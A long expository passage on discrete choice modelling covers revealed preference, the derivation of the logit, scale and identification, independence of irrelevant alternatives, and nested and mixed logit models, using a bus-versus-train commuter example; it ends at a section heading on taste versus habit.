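# Inferring human utilities from choices with random utility models and recurrent neural networks

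## Inferring what people want from what they choose

People's choices are evidence of what they value. Economists, psychologists and transport planners use that evidence to estimate quantities that nobody can measure directly, such as how much money 15 minutes is worth to a commuter. Suppose a commuter chooses between the bus and the train every weekday morning. The train arrives 15 minutes sooner and costs 2 dollars more. On Monday the commuter takes the train.

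Suppose this person cares only about fare and travel time, knows both, and takes the better option. Then saving 15 minutes must be worth at least 2 dollars, or 8 dollars an hour. On Tuesday, track repairs reduce the train's lead to 10 minutes, the fare gap grows to 3 dollars, and the commuter takes the bus, so saving an hour is worth at most 18 dollars. These two choices put the value of the commuter's time between 8 and 18 dollars an hour, and choices on more mornings with other fares would narrow the range.

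The inference depends mostly on these assumptions. The record of choices would be the same whether the commuter took the train because a friend rides it, because it was raining at the bus stop, out of habit, or without having looked at the bus timetable.

The utility of an option is a number representing how much a person values it, and the person prefers the option with the higher utility. The choice set is the finite list of options the person picks from, here bus and train. Anyone who knew the commuter's utilities could work out the choice by finding the highest one. The observer has to infer the utilities from the choices, which is the inverse problem. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and colleagues (2023), in *The Inversion Problem*, compare it to sonar. A submarine records how long sound takes to come back, but converting those times into distances requires physics, because the speed of sound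 depends on the water's temperature, pressure and salinity. Likewise, inferring preferences from choices requires some account of how preferences produce choices, and observing more choices would not correct a wrong account.

Researchers can infer preferences from observed choices, which people make in real life, or stated choices, which they make in a survey. *Exploring women's preferences for birth settings in England*, a health survey, describes this as the difference between asking "What did you do?" and "What would you do?" Observed choices have real consequences, but the researcher does not control the options. If the fast train is always the expensive one, no amount of data will separate a taste for speed from an indifference to cost. For stated choices, the researcher invents the options, varies each attribute separately (in the birth survey, the time to see a doctor ranged from under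 10 minutes to over 60) and asks people to pick. Because these choices have no real consequences, they may not match what people would actually do. In *Consistency between stated and revealed preferences*, Lambooij, Harmsen and colleagues (2015) compared parents' survey answers with their actual decisions about vaccinating a newborn for hepatitis B, and noted how little evidence existed on whether such answers predict real behaviour.

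### Consistent choosers and real ones

Revealed preference theory, which Paul Samuelson began in 1938, works out what follows from choices that contain no noise at all. If a shopper buys basket A when basket B cost no more, then A is at least as good as B to that shopper; if B was strictly cheaper, A is better. The theory rules out cycles, such as buying A when B was cheaper one week and B when A was cheaper the next. Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that it rules out nothing else. As Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024) explain in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, a set of purchases is free of such cycles exactly when some continuous utility function that rises with the amount consumed can explain all of them. To run the test, write $x^t$ for the basket bought in period $t$ and $p^t$ for the prices, and look for numbers $u^t$ and positive numbers $\lambda^t$ such that, for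 every pair of periods $s$ and $t$,

$$u^s \le u^t + \lambda^t\, p^t \cdot (x^s - x^t).$$

A computer can quickly determine whether a solution exists. If one does, $u^t$ can serve as the utility of the basket bought in period $t$, and $\lambda^t$ as the utility of one more unit of money in that period.

This theorem needs the assumption that more is better. Without it, as Dziewulski and colleagues point out, a constant utility function explains any record of choices, since a person who is indifferent between all options may pick any of them. The utility function that the theorem provides is also not unique, because any other function that ranks the options in the same order predicts the same choices. A commuter who takes the train every day at the same fares and times has revealed a preference for the train, but not its strength.

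People eventually fail the test because they choose differently when they face the same options again. Agranov and Ortoleva (2015), in *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, had 80 people choose between lotteries and asked some of the questions three times, spaced far apart. About 90 percent of participants changed their answer to at least one repeated question. Later in the session, participants were told that they would get the same question three times in a row, and 71 percent still varied their answers. Nearly all the variation occurred on questions where neither lottery was clearly better.

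Researchers dispute why people vary their answers to a repeated question, and the reason affects what a choice frequency means. Preferences may fluctuate with mood or attention, people may have stable preferences but make mistakes, or they may mix their answers on purpose as a hedge. Agranov and Ortoleva favour the last explanation, since 79 percent of those who varied their answers in a row said afterwards that they had meant to. Alós-Ferrer, Buckenmaier and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Choice Stochastic?*, reanalysed those data and found a weakness in the design. The lottery pairs were either nearly equal in utility or far apart, with nothing in between, so the effect of closeness was counted as an effect of the question being "hard". In their own first experiment, they used 57 pairs, estimated each person's utilities from 20 of them and tested the rest. People were less consistent the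 closer the two utilities were. How often people chose an explicit randomising device did not match how often they varied their repeated choices. These results are fairly good evidence that most inconsistency comes from near-indifference and not from a wish to randomise, although some people do choose to flip a coin when offered one.

Choices can also appear random when the person is entirely consistent. *Stochastic heuristics for decisions under risk and uncertainty* compares a deterministic chooser to the roll of a die, because both look random to an observer who cannot see every variable that determines the outcome. For example, the observer may know the fares and the timetable but not that it is raining or that the commuter has a meeting at nine.

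For all these reasons the observer needs a model that gives each option a probability. If people waver more when two options are close, then how often they pick the train also indicates how much better they find it, which choices without noise could not show. But these frequencies can mislead, as Bhatia and Loomes (2017) show in *Noisy Preferences in Risky Choice*. In their example, a person chooses between 5 dollars for certain and an even chance of 10 dollars or nothing. The person's taste for risk varies from moment to moment, and the certain sum has the higher utility 60 percent of the time. The person also sometimes picks the option with the lower utility by mistake, but less often when the gap in utility is large. The gaps are larger in the moments that favour the gamble, so most of the mistakes are choices of the gamble over the certain sum, and the person takes the gamble 53 percent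 of the time. An observer who assumed that the person prefers the more frequent choice would get their attitude to risk backwards.

### Predicting choices and learning values

An observer might want to predict the commuter's choice tomorrow if fares and timetables stay the same. A transport agency more often wants to predict choices after a change, such as a fare rise, a new line or a closure. Someone deciding whether the new line is worth building wants to learn what the commuter values. A model can easily succeed at one of these aims and fail at another.

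The rule "the commuter will do whatever they did yesterday" may be right 19 mornings out of 20 for a person of regular habits. But it doesn't help predict how the commuter would respond to a doubled fare, or show how they trade minutes against dollars.

More elaborate models can fail in the same way. *Discrete Choice Analysis with Machine Learning Capabilities* (Aboutaleb, Danaf and colleagues, 2021) uses an example from the economist Susan Athey. Hotels raise their prices in high season, so high prices go together with full rooms. A model fitted to such records will estimate occupancy very well from published room rates, but it will also predict that a luxury tax on rooms would make hotels fuller. The tax changes prices without changing the season, and the records don't separate the effects of the two. A related problem arises at prices outside the observed range. No data constrain the fitted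 curve there, so it can take any shape, and only an assumption such as "demand falls as price rises" keeps its predictions plausible.

An economist's model that left out the season would forecast the effect of the tax just as badly, so this is not a case against machine learning in particular. Aboutaleb and colleagues argue that conclusions about a change need assumptions as well as data, and that econometric models have the advantage that their assumptions are explicit, so readers can object to them.

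A model can predict people's choices accurately and still be wrong about what they prefer, as a strike on the London Underground illustrates. The strike, on 5 and 6 February 2014, closed 171 of the 270 stations for at least part of the time. *The Benefits of Forced Experimentation* (Larcom, Rauch and Willems, 2015) used travel-card records to follow commuters before, during and after it. Some of those forced onto a new route stayed on it after every station had reopened, although it had been available before the strike. A model trained on the January records would have predicted January's journeys very well, but it would have wrongly predicted that these commuters would return to their old route on 7 February and wrongly inferred that they preferred it. The lasting changes were larger where the schematic Tube map distorts distances more, which suggests that the commuters had lacked information.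 Two days is also a short time to form a habit, which makes it less likely that they had merely swapped one habit for another.

Ignorance is only one reason people's behaviour can differ from what they value. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and colleagues imagine a "smart" pantry that restocks itself by learning what its owner eats. The owner cannot resist crisps, so used to keep only small bags in the house. The pantry detects that the crisps run out and orders bigger bags. Its predictions of what the owner will eat are excellent, and would stay excellent after the change because the owner does eat the bigger bags, but its inference about what the owner wants is wrong.

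The article with the hypothetical pantry example also reports an audit of Facebook. The algorithm that ranks posts placed those by friends of another race lower than those by friends of the user's own race, although users said they valued both about equally. Two other findings make it less likely that this gap arose only because users gave socially acceptable answers. The algorithm that suggests new friends, a choice people make more deliberately, showed no such pattern, and time pressure seemed to increase the bias in a laboratory version of the task. The ranking algorithm had apparently learned from quick, automatic clicks.

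### How to score a prediction

Researchers nearly always compare models by their predictive scores. The basic precaution is to test a model on held-out data, meaning choices not used to fit it. A flexible model can fit chance patterns in its data as closely as real regularities, and it then does much worse on new cases. With choices recorded on 200 mornings, an analyst might fit the model on 150 and score it on the other 50.

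The hit rate is the share of cases in which the outcome a model rates most probable is the one that occurs. If a lamp is off in 95 of 100 held-out minutes, a model that always predicts "off" has a hit rate of 95 percent, even though it has learned nothing about when the lamp goes on.

Log loss is calculated from the probabilities themselves. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what actually happened, averaged over all minutes, and lower is better. Confident mistakes increase the loss greatly, and a model that gives probability zero to something that then happens has an infinite loss.

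AUC ("area under the curve") measures ranking. It is the chance that the model gave a randomly chosen minute when the lamp was on a higher score than a randomly chosen minute when it was off, with ties counting as half. A model that gives every minute the same score has an AUC of 0.5, the same as guessing. Three models of the lamp show how the measures differ.

| Probability of "on" that the model gives | Hit rate | Log loss | AUC |
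|---|---|---|---|
| 5% in every minute | 95% | 0.199 | 0.5 |
| 0.1% in every minute | 95% | 0.346 | 0.5 |
| 30% when the lamp is on, 4% when it is off | 95% | 0.099 | 1.0 |

These models have the same hit rate. AUC is higher for the model that identifies when the lamp is on, but it doesn't measure whether the probabilities are accurate. The lamp was on in every minute to which that model assigned a 30 percent probability. AUC depends only on the order of the scores, not their sizes. This matters when inferring utilities from a model, because a value of time depends on those sizes.

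These scores only measure how well a model predicts choices under the conditions in which the data were collected. Held-out mornings from the same months have the same fares and timetable as the mornings used for fitting. Testing predictions after a fare rise requires holding out data from after a fare rise. Learned utilities are even harder to check, because the held-out data don't include the commuter's true utilities.

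### Two families of models

A discrete choice model is a statistical model that gives the probability of a person choosing each option in a set. Random utility models are discrete choice models that assume each person picks the option with the highest utility. Part of that utility can be related to attributes the observer knows, such as fare and travel time, and the rest is random to the observer. The best-known random utility model, the logit model, has a simple formula for the probabilities. Fitting the model gives taste coefficients, such as the change in utility from one more minute of travel, which the analyst uses to compute the value of time.

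A recurrent network is a neural network that reads a person's choices in sequence, keeps a memory of earlier steps, and gives a probability for each option at the next step. The LSTM (long short-term memory) is a version that can retain events from further back. These models don't require the assumption that the person maximises anything. The network computes the probabilities from a score for each option, but those scores are not necessarily utilities.

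Other methods for predicting choices include decision trees, random forests, Gaussian processes and hybrids built on psychological theories (*An analysis of machine learning approaches for enhancing decision-making*, 2026). Liang (2025), in *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models*, reports that machine learning can now outperform classic economic models at predicting the outcomes of bargaining, choice under uncertainty, and people's future jobs and wages. Choice modellers have still been slow to switch. *Machine Learning Meets Microeconomics* (2017) attributes their reluctance to the lack of a link between machine learning and any economic theory of how people decide. It quotes a 1973 warning by Moshe Ben-Akiva, one of the field's founders, that a model can reproduce its data perfectly and still be useless for prediction if its assumptions about behaviour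 are wrong. The warning applies equally to a random utility model with the wrong utility function, which will produce a value of time whether or not commuters weighed minutes against dollars.

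## How random utility models turn choices into utilities

In a random utility model, the utility of option $j$ is the sum of its observed part, $V_j$, and its random part, $\varepsilon_j$:

$$U_j = V_j + \varepsilon_j.$$

Because the person picks the option with the highest total, an analyst who knows only $V$ but assumes a probability distribution for $\varepsilon$ can work out how probable each choice is:

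$$P_i = \Pr(V_i + \varepsilon_i > V_j + \varepsilon_j \text{ for every other option } j).$$

Suppose the commuter's observed utility is $-0.04$ for each minute of travel and $-0.20$ for each dollar of fare. These two numbers are the taste coefficients, and both are negative because people dislike longer trips and higher fares. The bus takes 40 minutes and costs 2 dollars, so its observed utility is $-1.6 - 0.4 = -2.0$. The train takes 25 minutes and costs 4 dollars, which gives $-1.0 - 0.8 = -1.8$.

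Before the random parts are added, the train's utility is 0.2 higher than the bus's. Dividing the time coefficient by the cost coefficient gives the value of time, which is 20 cents a minute, or 12 dollars an hour. The 15 minutes saved are therefore worth 3 dollars, and the train costs only 2 dollars more, so it is better by 1 dollar. The commuter will still take the bus on many mornings, because the random parts can easily outweigh a dollar.

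### From judging weights to choosing trains

The idea began in psychology in 1927, when L. L. Thurstone proposed that when a person compares two things, such as two weights, each produces an impression whose strength varies from one occasion to the next. The person goes by whichever impression is stronger at that moment, so they will sometimes judge the lighter of two nearly equal weights to be heavier. Thurstone assumed that the strengths of these impressions follow a normal distribution.

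In 1959, R. Duncan Luce instead started from the choice probabilities, assuming that the odds of choosing A over B are the same whatever other options are available. It follows that each option has a positive weight, and that its probability of being chosen is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights in the choice set.

The economist Daniel McFadden connected these ideas to consumer theory. In *Conditional Logit Analysis of Qualitative Choice Behavior*, a working paper published as a book chapter in 1974, McFadden (1972) made the weights depend on the attributes of the options, so that an analyst could estimate them from data. McFadden later explained in Access Magazine that tastes vary across the population, and the attributes of the options determine a tipping point in that distribution at which people switch from one option to another.

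In Thurstone's model, the randomness is within one person, while in McFadden's it comes mostly from differences between people. A probability of 0.55 for the train could therefore mean that one commuter takes it on 55 mornings in 100, or that 55 of 100 commuters with the same fares and times take it every morning. If each person appears in the data only once, the two cases look identical. Distinguishing them requires repeated choices by the same people, which introduce other complications, such as habit.

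### Deriving the logit formula

The logit model assumes that the random parts are independent draws from the same Gumbel distribution. This is a single-peaked distribution with a longer tail on the right, and the probability that a draw falls below $x$ is

$$F(x) = \exp(-e^{-x}).$$

Betancourt (2026), in *Discrete Choice Modeling*, motivates the Gumbel distribution as one of the few distributions that the maximum of many random draws can converge to. It would suit a person whose utility for an option reflects the best case among many possibilities. In practice, it is popular because it gives a simple formula for the choice probabilities, which most other extreme value distributions do not.

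To derive the formula, start by supposing that the random part of option $i$ happens to equal $x$. Option $i$ then beats option $j$ if $\varepsilon_j$ is less than $V_i - V_j + x$, which has probability

$$F(V_i - V_j + x) = \exp(-e^{-x}\, e^{V_j - V_i}).$$

Because the draws are independent, the probability that $i$ beats all the others is the product of these terms. The next step is to average that product over all the values $x$ could take, weighting each by its density, $e^{-x}\exp(-e^{-x})$. Multiplying exponentials adds their exponents, so everything collects into one expression:

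$$P_i = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} e^{-x} \exp(-e^{-x} S_i)\, dx, \qquad S_i = \sum_k e^{V_k - V_i}.$$

The sum $S_i$ runs over all the options, including $i$ itself, whose term is 1 and comes from the density. Substituting $t = e^{-x}$ turns the integral into

$$P_i = \int_0^{\infty} e^{-t S_i}\, dt = \frac{1}{S_i} = \frac{e^{V_i}}{\sum_k e^{V_k}}.$$

For the train, $S$ is $1 + e^{-0.2} = 1.819$, so the probability is $1/1.819 = 0.55$.

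McFadden's model thus has the same form as Luce's, with weights $e^{V}$. Computer scientists call the formula the softmax and use it to turn a recurrent network's output scores into probabilities. With two options, it is also the usual model for people's judgements of which AI answer is better.

People who maximise utility with Gumbel noise will choose according to this formula, but choices that fit the formula may have arisen in some other way. McFadden (1976) remarked in *Quantal Choice Analysis* that analysts can use the logit, or misuse it, without reference to any theory of choice. In that case the coefficients describe how the probabilities vary with fares and times, and the fit alone does not justify calling them tastes.

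### Estimating the coefficients

So far the coefficients were given. In practice, the analyst has to estimate them, nearly always by maximum likelihood, which means finding the coefficients that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. If $P_n$ is the probability that the model gives to the choice actually made on morning $n$, the quantity to maximise is

$$LL = \sum_n \ln P_n.$$

The log-likelihood is the log loss with its sign reversed and without the averaging, so maximum likelihood finds the coefficients with the lowest log loss on the fitting data. When observed utility is a weighted sum of attributes, as it is here, the log-likelihood has no lower local maxima where a search could get stuck. At the maximum, the total minutes and total dollars of the chosen options match the totals the model predicts.

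Suppose the train is 15 minutes faster and costs 2 dollars more every morning, and the commuter takes it 55 percent of the time. The observed utilities must then differ by $\ln(0.55/0.45)$, or about 0.2. Coefficients of $-0.04$ per minute and $-0.20$ per dollar produce that difference, but so do $-0.02$ and $-0.05$, and the second pair implies a value of time of 24 dollars an hour. Observing more mornings with the same time and price differences would not help us choose between the two pairs.

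Now add mornings with track repairs, when the train's lead is 10 minutes and the surcharge is 3 dollars. On these the commuter takes the train 45 percent of the time, so the difference is about $-0.2$. Writing $b$ and $c$ for the sizes of the time and cost coefficients, the two kinds of morning give

$$15b - 2c = 0.2, \qquad 10b - 3c = -0.2.$$

The only solution is $b = 0.04$ and $c = 0.20$, so the value of time is 12 dollars an hour. With more attributes and more varied mornings, no coefficients fit the data exactly, and maximum likelihood finds the ones that make the observed choices most probable.

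A model with exactly the right coefficients predicts this commuter's choices only slightly better than a coin toss. Its hit rate is 55 percent and its log loss is 0.688, compared with 50 percent and 0.693 for the coin. A poor predictive score can reflect how much of the choice depends on things the analyst did not record, and it is no evidence that the model's value of time is wrong.

Utilities are harder to estimate for a perfectly consistent commuter. If the commuter takes the train on every ordinary morning and the bus on every morning with repairs, larger coefficients always fit better, because they push the predicted probabilities closer to 0 and 1. The likelihood therefore has no maximum, and any value of time between 8 and 18 dollars an hour is consistent with the choices. The model can narrow that range to a single estimate when the commuter sometimes chooses differently under the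 same conditions.

### Level, scale and ratios

The table gives the commuter's utilities under four sets of assumptions, with the random parts drawn from the same Gumbel distribution throughout.

| Change to the model | Utility of bus | Utility of train | Probability of train | Value of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −2.0 | −1.8 | 0.55 | $12 an hour |
| Add 10 to both utilities | 8.0 | 8.2 | 0.55 | $12 an hour |
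| Double both coefficients | −4.0 | −3.6 | 0.60 | $12 an hour |
| Double the time coefficient only | −3.6 | −2.8 | 0.69 | $24 an hour |

Adding the same amount to every option's utility doesn't change the choice probabilities, because only differences in utility enter the formula. Choices between bus and train therefore can't show whether someone loves travelling or dreads it. Analysts usually set the utility of one option to zero, or leave out its constant, and measure the others against it.

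Doubling both coefficients does change the probability, from 0.55 to 0.60, so the data can distinguish the first row of the table from the third. But they cannot show what produced the larger coefficients. The Gumbel distribution used so far has a fixed width, with a standard deviation of 1.28. If the analyst lets that width vary, the formula becomes

$$P_i = \frac{e^{\mu V_i}}{\sum_k e^{\mu V_k}},$$

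where a larger $\mu$ means less noise. The variance of each random part is $\pi^2/(6\mu^2)$, as the textbook chapter *The Multinomial Logit Model* gives it. The scale $\mu$ always multiplies the taste coefficients, and Bierlaire, in *Derivation of the logit model*, points out that only those products are identified. Analysts set $\mu$ to 1 by convention. A reported time coefficient of $-0.08$ may then describe a person who minds delay twice as much as before, or a person with the old tastes whose choices contain half as much noise.

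The noise in each option's utility has a standard deviation of 1.28, which is about 6.40 dollars at a cost coefficient of $-0.20$. This is much larger than the train's advantage of 1 dollar. Doubling both coefficients is equivalent to halving the noise to 3.20 dollars while the advantage stays at 1 dollar.

The value of time does not depend on $\mu$, because it is a ratio of two coefficients and $\mu$ cancels. Doubling only the time coefficient raises the value of time to 24 dollars an hour. A change in noise could not do this, because it would change both coefficients in the same proportion.

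Bierlaire adds that a scale the data cannot identify still exists, and that analysts have to remember it when they apply the model in a particular setting. In a survey, the options may differ only in fare and time, but at a real station crowds and delays also affect the choice. Someone with the same tastes in both places would therefore show larger coefficients in the survey. An analyst who used those coefficients to forecast real journeys would overestimate the reaction to a fare rise, even with the correct value of time.

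The same ambiguity makes it hard to compare people. Suppose Ana's coefficients are $-0.04$ and $-0.20$, and Ben's are $-0.08$ and $-0.40$. Both value an hour at 12 dollars. If we assume that everyone has the same noise, we conclude that Ben cares twice as much as Ana about both time and money. But he could also have the same tastes as Ana and choose more consistently. Betancourt fixes one person's scale at 1 and measures everyone else's relative to it, but choices alone cannot separate those relative scales from tastes unless the model also assumes some relationship between the two people's tastes.

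So a planner cannot conclude from the coefficients that a faster train would do Ben more good than Ana. *Perception-Theoretic Foundations of Weighted Utilitarianism* (Argenziano and Gilboa, 2018) makes such comparisons possible by assuming that the smallest difference a person can notice is a common unit of utility. Francis Edgeworth suggested this in 1881. If "noticing" means picking the better option three times out of four, the observed utilities must differ by $\ln 3$, or about 1.1. That is worth about 5.50 dollars to Ana and 2.75 to Ben, so a dollar would count for twice as much when it goes to Ben.

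Whether that conclusion is right depends on why Ben is more consistent. If he just reads timetables more carefully, it seems odd to give his dollars double weight. Comparing people in money avoids the problem of noise, but it assumes that a dollar is worth as much to a rich commuter as to a poor one.

### The red bus and the blue bus

Dividing one logit probability by another leaves

$$\frac{P_i}{P_j} = e^{V_i - V_j}.$$

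No other option appears in this ratio, so the odds of train against bus are 0.55 to 0.45, or 1.22, whether or not the commuter could also cycle, drive or take a taxi. This property, which Luce assumed in 1959, is called independence of irrelevant alternatives.

It lets an analyst remove an option and immediately recalculate the other probabilities, or pool data from people who had different choice sets. But it leads to absurd forecasts when some options closely resemble each other. The standard example comes from Gerard Debreu's 1960 criticism of Luce. *Debreu's choice model* restates it with a car and two buses, and it works equally well with the commuter's train.

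Suppose the existing bus is blue, and the company adds a red bus with the same route, timetable and fare. Commuters don't care about the colour, so the train should keep its 55 percent and the two buses should share the remaining 45. In the logit model, the red bus has the same observed utility as the blue one, and each bus must keep odds of 1 to 1.22 against the train. The model therefore predicts 38 percent for the train and 31 percent for each bus, which means that 17 percent of all commuters would leave the train because the company added a bus of a different colour.

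The mistake comes from assuming that the random parts are independent. Most of what makes a bus attractive or unattractive on a given morning, such as rain at the stop, applies equally to both buses. The logit model instead draws a separate random part for the red bus, which raises the chance that at least one bus has a higher utility than the train.

Removing an option causes the opposite error. Suppose the true shares are 55 percent for the train and 22.5 percent for each bus, and the company withdraws the red bus. Its passengers would board the blue bus, but the logit model would predict that most of them switch to the train, raising the train's share to 71 percent.

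As Betancourt notes, the logit's forecast may be reasonable if a second bus shortens the wait or frees up seats. More importantly, he points out that data from a single choice set contain no information about how people substitute between options. A logit model with a constant for each option can reproduce the 55, 22.5 and 22.5 percent shares exactly. It would do just as well on held-out mornings with the same three options, so the error would appear only after the red bus was removed.

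### Correlated random parts

One remedy is to let the random parts of similar options be correlated. The probit model gives these parts a joint normal distribution, as in Thurstone's work, and the analyst can estimate the correlations. If the random parts for the two buses are perfectly correlated, the buses always tie, and adding the second doesn't reduce the train's share. Wise and Hausman (1978), in *A Conditional Probit Model for Qualitative Choice*, called the logit's independence property quite unrealistic in many situations. They offered a feasible way to estimate a model that drops this property and lets tastes differ between people.

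Each choice probability in a probit is an integral with one dimension fewer than there are options. It has no formula like the logit's, so computers approximate it by simulation. The number of free parameters describing the random parts also grows quickly. After fixing the level and the scale, there are two with three options and 44 with ten. Most data sets have too little variation in the choice sets to estimate that many parameters, so analysts impose some structure.

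The nested logit model, which Heckman (2023), in *Probabilistic Choice Models*, covers alongside probit as a way round some of the logit's limitations, imposes a simple structure and keeps a formula. The analyst sorts the options into groups, or nests, and the random parts are correlated only within a nest. With the two buses in one nest and the train on its own, the probability of the train is

$$P_{\text{train}} = \frac{e^{V_{\text{train}}}}{e^{V_{\text{train}}} + \left(e^{V_{\text{red}}/\lambda} + e^{V_{\text{blue}}/\lambda}\right)^{\lambda}}.$$

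The number $\lambda$ lies between 0 and 1 and measures how distinct the options in the nest are. When it is 1, the formula reduces to the logit, and the train's share after the red bus arrives is 38 percent. At 0.5, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.75 between the buses, the share is 46 percent. As $\lambda$ approaches 0, the share returns to 55 percent.

The analyst must choose the nests in advance. This is easy with painted buses, but it is much less obvious whether a park-and-ride scheme belongs with the cars or the trains. Within each nest, independence of irrelevant alternatives still holds.

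### Tastes that differ between people

The mixed logit model starts from differences in taste. Each person follows a logit model with personal coefficients $\beta$, and these vary across the population according to a distribution $G$ that the analyst estimates. The probability that a randomly chosen person picks option $i$ is the average of the individual probabilities:

$$P_i = \int \frac{e^{\beta \cdot x_i}}{\sum_k e^{\beta \cdot x_k}}\, dG(\beta),$$

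where $x_i$ is the list of attributes of option $i$, and $\beta \cdot x_i$ is the sum of its attributes multiplied by their coefficients.

Averaging over people with different tastes is enough to break the independence property. Suppose half of a city's commuters prefer trains and take one 95 percent of the time, while the other half prefer buses and take the train 15 percent of the time, so the train's overall share is 55 percent. When the red bus starts running, the logit formula reduces the two groups' train shares to 90 and 8 percent. The overall share falls to 49 percent, compared with 38 percent if everyone had the same tastes. Each commuter still obeys independence of irrelevant alternatives, but the new bus takes most of its riders from the existing bus.

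According to Train's standard textbook on these methods, the mixed logit removes three limitations of the logit by allowing random variation in tastes, any pattern of substitution, and unobserved factors that persist from one choice to the next. Researchers first applied it in 1980, to the demand for cars, but it became practical only when computers could simulate the integral. The computer draws many sets of coefficients from $G$, calculates the logit probability for each, and averages the results.

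*Mixed MNL Models for Discrete Response* (McFadden and Train, 2000) applies a mixed MNL model to a California survey that asked 4,654 people to choose among six vehicles that differed in fuel, size, price and other attributes. The coefficient on vehicle size had a mean of 1.4 and a standard deviation of 7.5. If those numbers described a normal distribution of tastes, about 42 percent of respondents would have a negative coefficient on size. McFadden and Train doubted this literal reading because they thought the variation was large enough to reflect correlations between unrecorded features of the vehicles as well as differences in taste.

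McFadden and Train also found that differences in taste can be very hard to detect. In one simulation, 1,000 people each chose once among three options, and a test looked for variation in one coefficient. Half of the people had a coefficient of 1.5 and half had −0.5, so they disagreed about whether the attribute was good or bad. The test detected this variation in only 8.2 percent of repetitions, barely more than its 5 percent false alarm rate when everyone had the same tastes. They note that this pattern is difficult to distinguish from additional Gumbel noise. When people instead differed over which of two attributes they cared about, the test detected the variation in 40 percent of repetitions. With only one choice per person, a population with opposed tastes can easily look like one with weak tastes and a lot of noise.

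### How far the mixed logit can stretch

McFadden and Train proved that mixed logit models can approximate the choice probabilities of any random utility model that meets certain conditions. For any margin of error, a single mixed logit model stays within that margin for every choice set and every kind of person the original model covers. The theorem requires utility to be a bounded, continuous function of the attributes, people's characteristics and the random terms. Attributes and characteristics must also stay within bounded ranges, the options must be distinct and limited in number, and ties must have probability zero.

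The proof approximates the true utility function with polynomials, using terms such as time, time squared and time multiplied by cost. It then adds independent Gumbel terms so small that they hardly affect the choices, so nearly all the randomness in the choices comes from variation in the coefficients.

McFadden and Train state two limits. The theorem guarantees that a suitable mixed logit exists, but doesn't show in practice which distribution of coefficients to use or how many polynomial terms the model needs. The data may also fail to identify the model's coefficients, or the estimates may grow without bound, for much the same reason as with the perfectly consistent commuter.

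Applied researchers often leave out the polynomial terms, and *Approximating Choice Data by Discrete Choice Models* (2026) works out the consequences. Suppose trains leave at 7, 8 and 9 o'clock and differ only in departure time, and utility is a coefficient multiplied by that time. A person with a positive coefficient likes the 9 o'clock train best and one with a negative coefficient likes the 7 o'clock best, so apart from noise nobody can like the 8 o'clock best. Giving the 8 o'clock train its own bonus helps only if everyone shares the taste for it, so it does not help if some people rank the trains 8, 7, 9 and others rank them 9, 7, 8. Adding the square of the departure time as a second attribute solves the problem.

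In general, a mixed logit can approximate every random utility model across choice sets only if no option's attributes are a weighted average of the other options' attributes, where the weights sum to one but may be negative. This requires the number of attributes to be at least the number of options minus one. Studies of cars, hospitals or groceries often have far more options than attributes.

The same paper examines sales of four DVDs with two recorded attributes. A linear mixed logit could not closely approximate half of the 24 possible rankings of those products, and no choice of coefficients could make many buyers switch between the first product and the third. In the paper's example, a shop earns most on the third product and must drop either the first or the second. If buyers of the first would switch to the third but buyers of the second would buy nothing, the shop should drop the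 first. A model that cannot represent that switch may lead the shop to drop the second instead.

Different sets of preferences can produce the same choice probabilities, so even a perfect approximation of those probabilities may not identify the preferences. Suppose half of a population ranks four options train, tram, bus, bicycle, and the other half ranks them tram, train, bicycle, bus. In a second population, half rank them train, tram, bicycle, bus, and the other half tram, train, bus, bicycle. In both populations, people choose the train and the tram equally often when both are available, and everyone takes whichever is available when only one is. When only the bus and the bicycle are available, people choose them equally often. The two populations therefore have the same choice probabilities for every choice set, although they have no ranking in common. If each person makes only one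 choice, even unlimited data could not determine whether the people who prefer the train to the tram also prefer the bus to the bicycle.

### Choices that no random utility model can explain

Despite this flexibility, random utility models imply that adding an option can never raise the probability of choosing another. Suppose the options are train, bus and some third option. Whenever the random parts give the train the highest utility of the three, the train also has a higher utility than the bus when the third option is absent. The train must therefore be at least as probable in the smaller choice set, whatever the distribution of the random parts and however they are correlated. This argument assumes only that the utilities of train and bus stay the same when the third option is added.

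This property is called regularity. It is the only restriction that random utility places on choice probabilities when there are three options, but four or more options bring further inequalities. The psychologist Jean-Claude Falmagne proved in 1978 that a random utility model can explain any choice probabilities that satisfy all these conditions.

People sometimes violate regularity, and the best-documented case is the decoy effect. Suppose the railway adds a slow train that takes 35 minutes and costs 4.50 dollars. It is slower and more expensive than the fast train but quicker than the bus, so it is clearly inferior only to the fast train. In a decoy effect, adding the slow train makes people more likely to choose the fast one. The logit model instead predicts that the fast train's share will fall from 55 to 41 percent, because the slow train, with an observed utility of $-2.3$, takes a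 quarter of the passengers.

Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto reported the effect in 1982, in hypothetical choices among products such as cars, beers and restaurants. In 2014, Shane Frederick, Leonard Lee and Ernest Baskin found that it was common when each option was a short list of numbers, but mostly disappeared when people saw pictures or tasted the products. The violation may therefore be more of a problem for surveys that present options as tables of attributes than for choices at a station.

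Where the effect does occur, no single number describes how much a person values the fast train, because the value depends on the other options available. An analyst can accommodate this by letting the utility of each option depend on the whole choice set. McFadden and Train mention one such model, sometimes called the "mother logit", in which each option's score may depend on the attributes of all the others, and which need not be consistent with random utility. *Approximating Choice Data by Discrete Choice Models* describes the extreme case, in which a model with a separate constant for every option in every choice set can reproduce any pattern of choices. But the data contain no information about the constants for a choice set that nobody has faced, so the analyst has to make them up before forecasting the effect of a new line or a closure.

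## Random utility models of repeated choices

A commuter who took the train yesterday will probably take it again today, for two main reasons. The first is that some people have a lasting taste for the train, because they like to read on it or live next to the station, and would favour it today whatever they did yesterday. The second is state dependence, a real effect of past choices on present utility. For example, the commuter may have learned the timetable or strengthened a habit by taking the train yesterday.

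A random utility model can include both lasting taste and state dependence. For lasting taste, the analyst gives each person their own constant for the train, or their own coefficients as in the mixed logit, and holds these fixed across that person's choices. For state dependence, the analyst treats yesterday's choice as another attribute of today's options. A comparison with a recurrent network is fair only if the random utility model has such terms, because otherwise only the network can use a person's history.

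### Telling taste from habit

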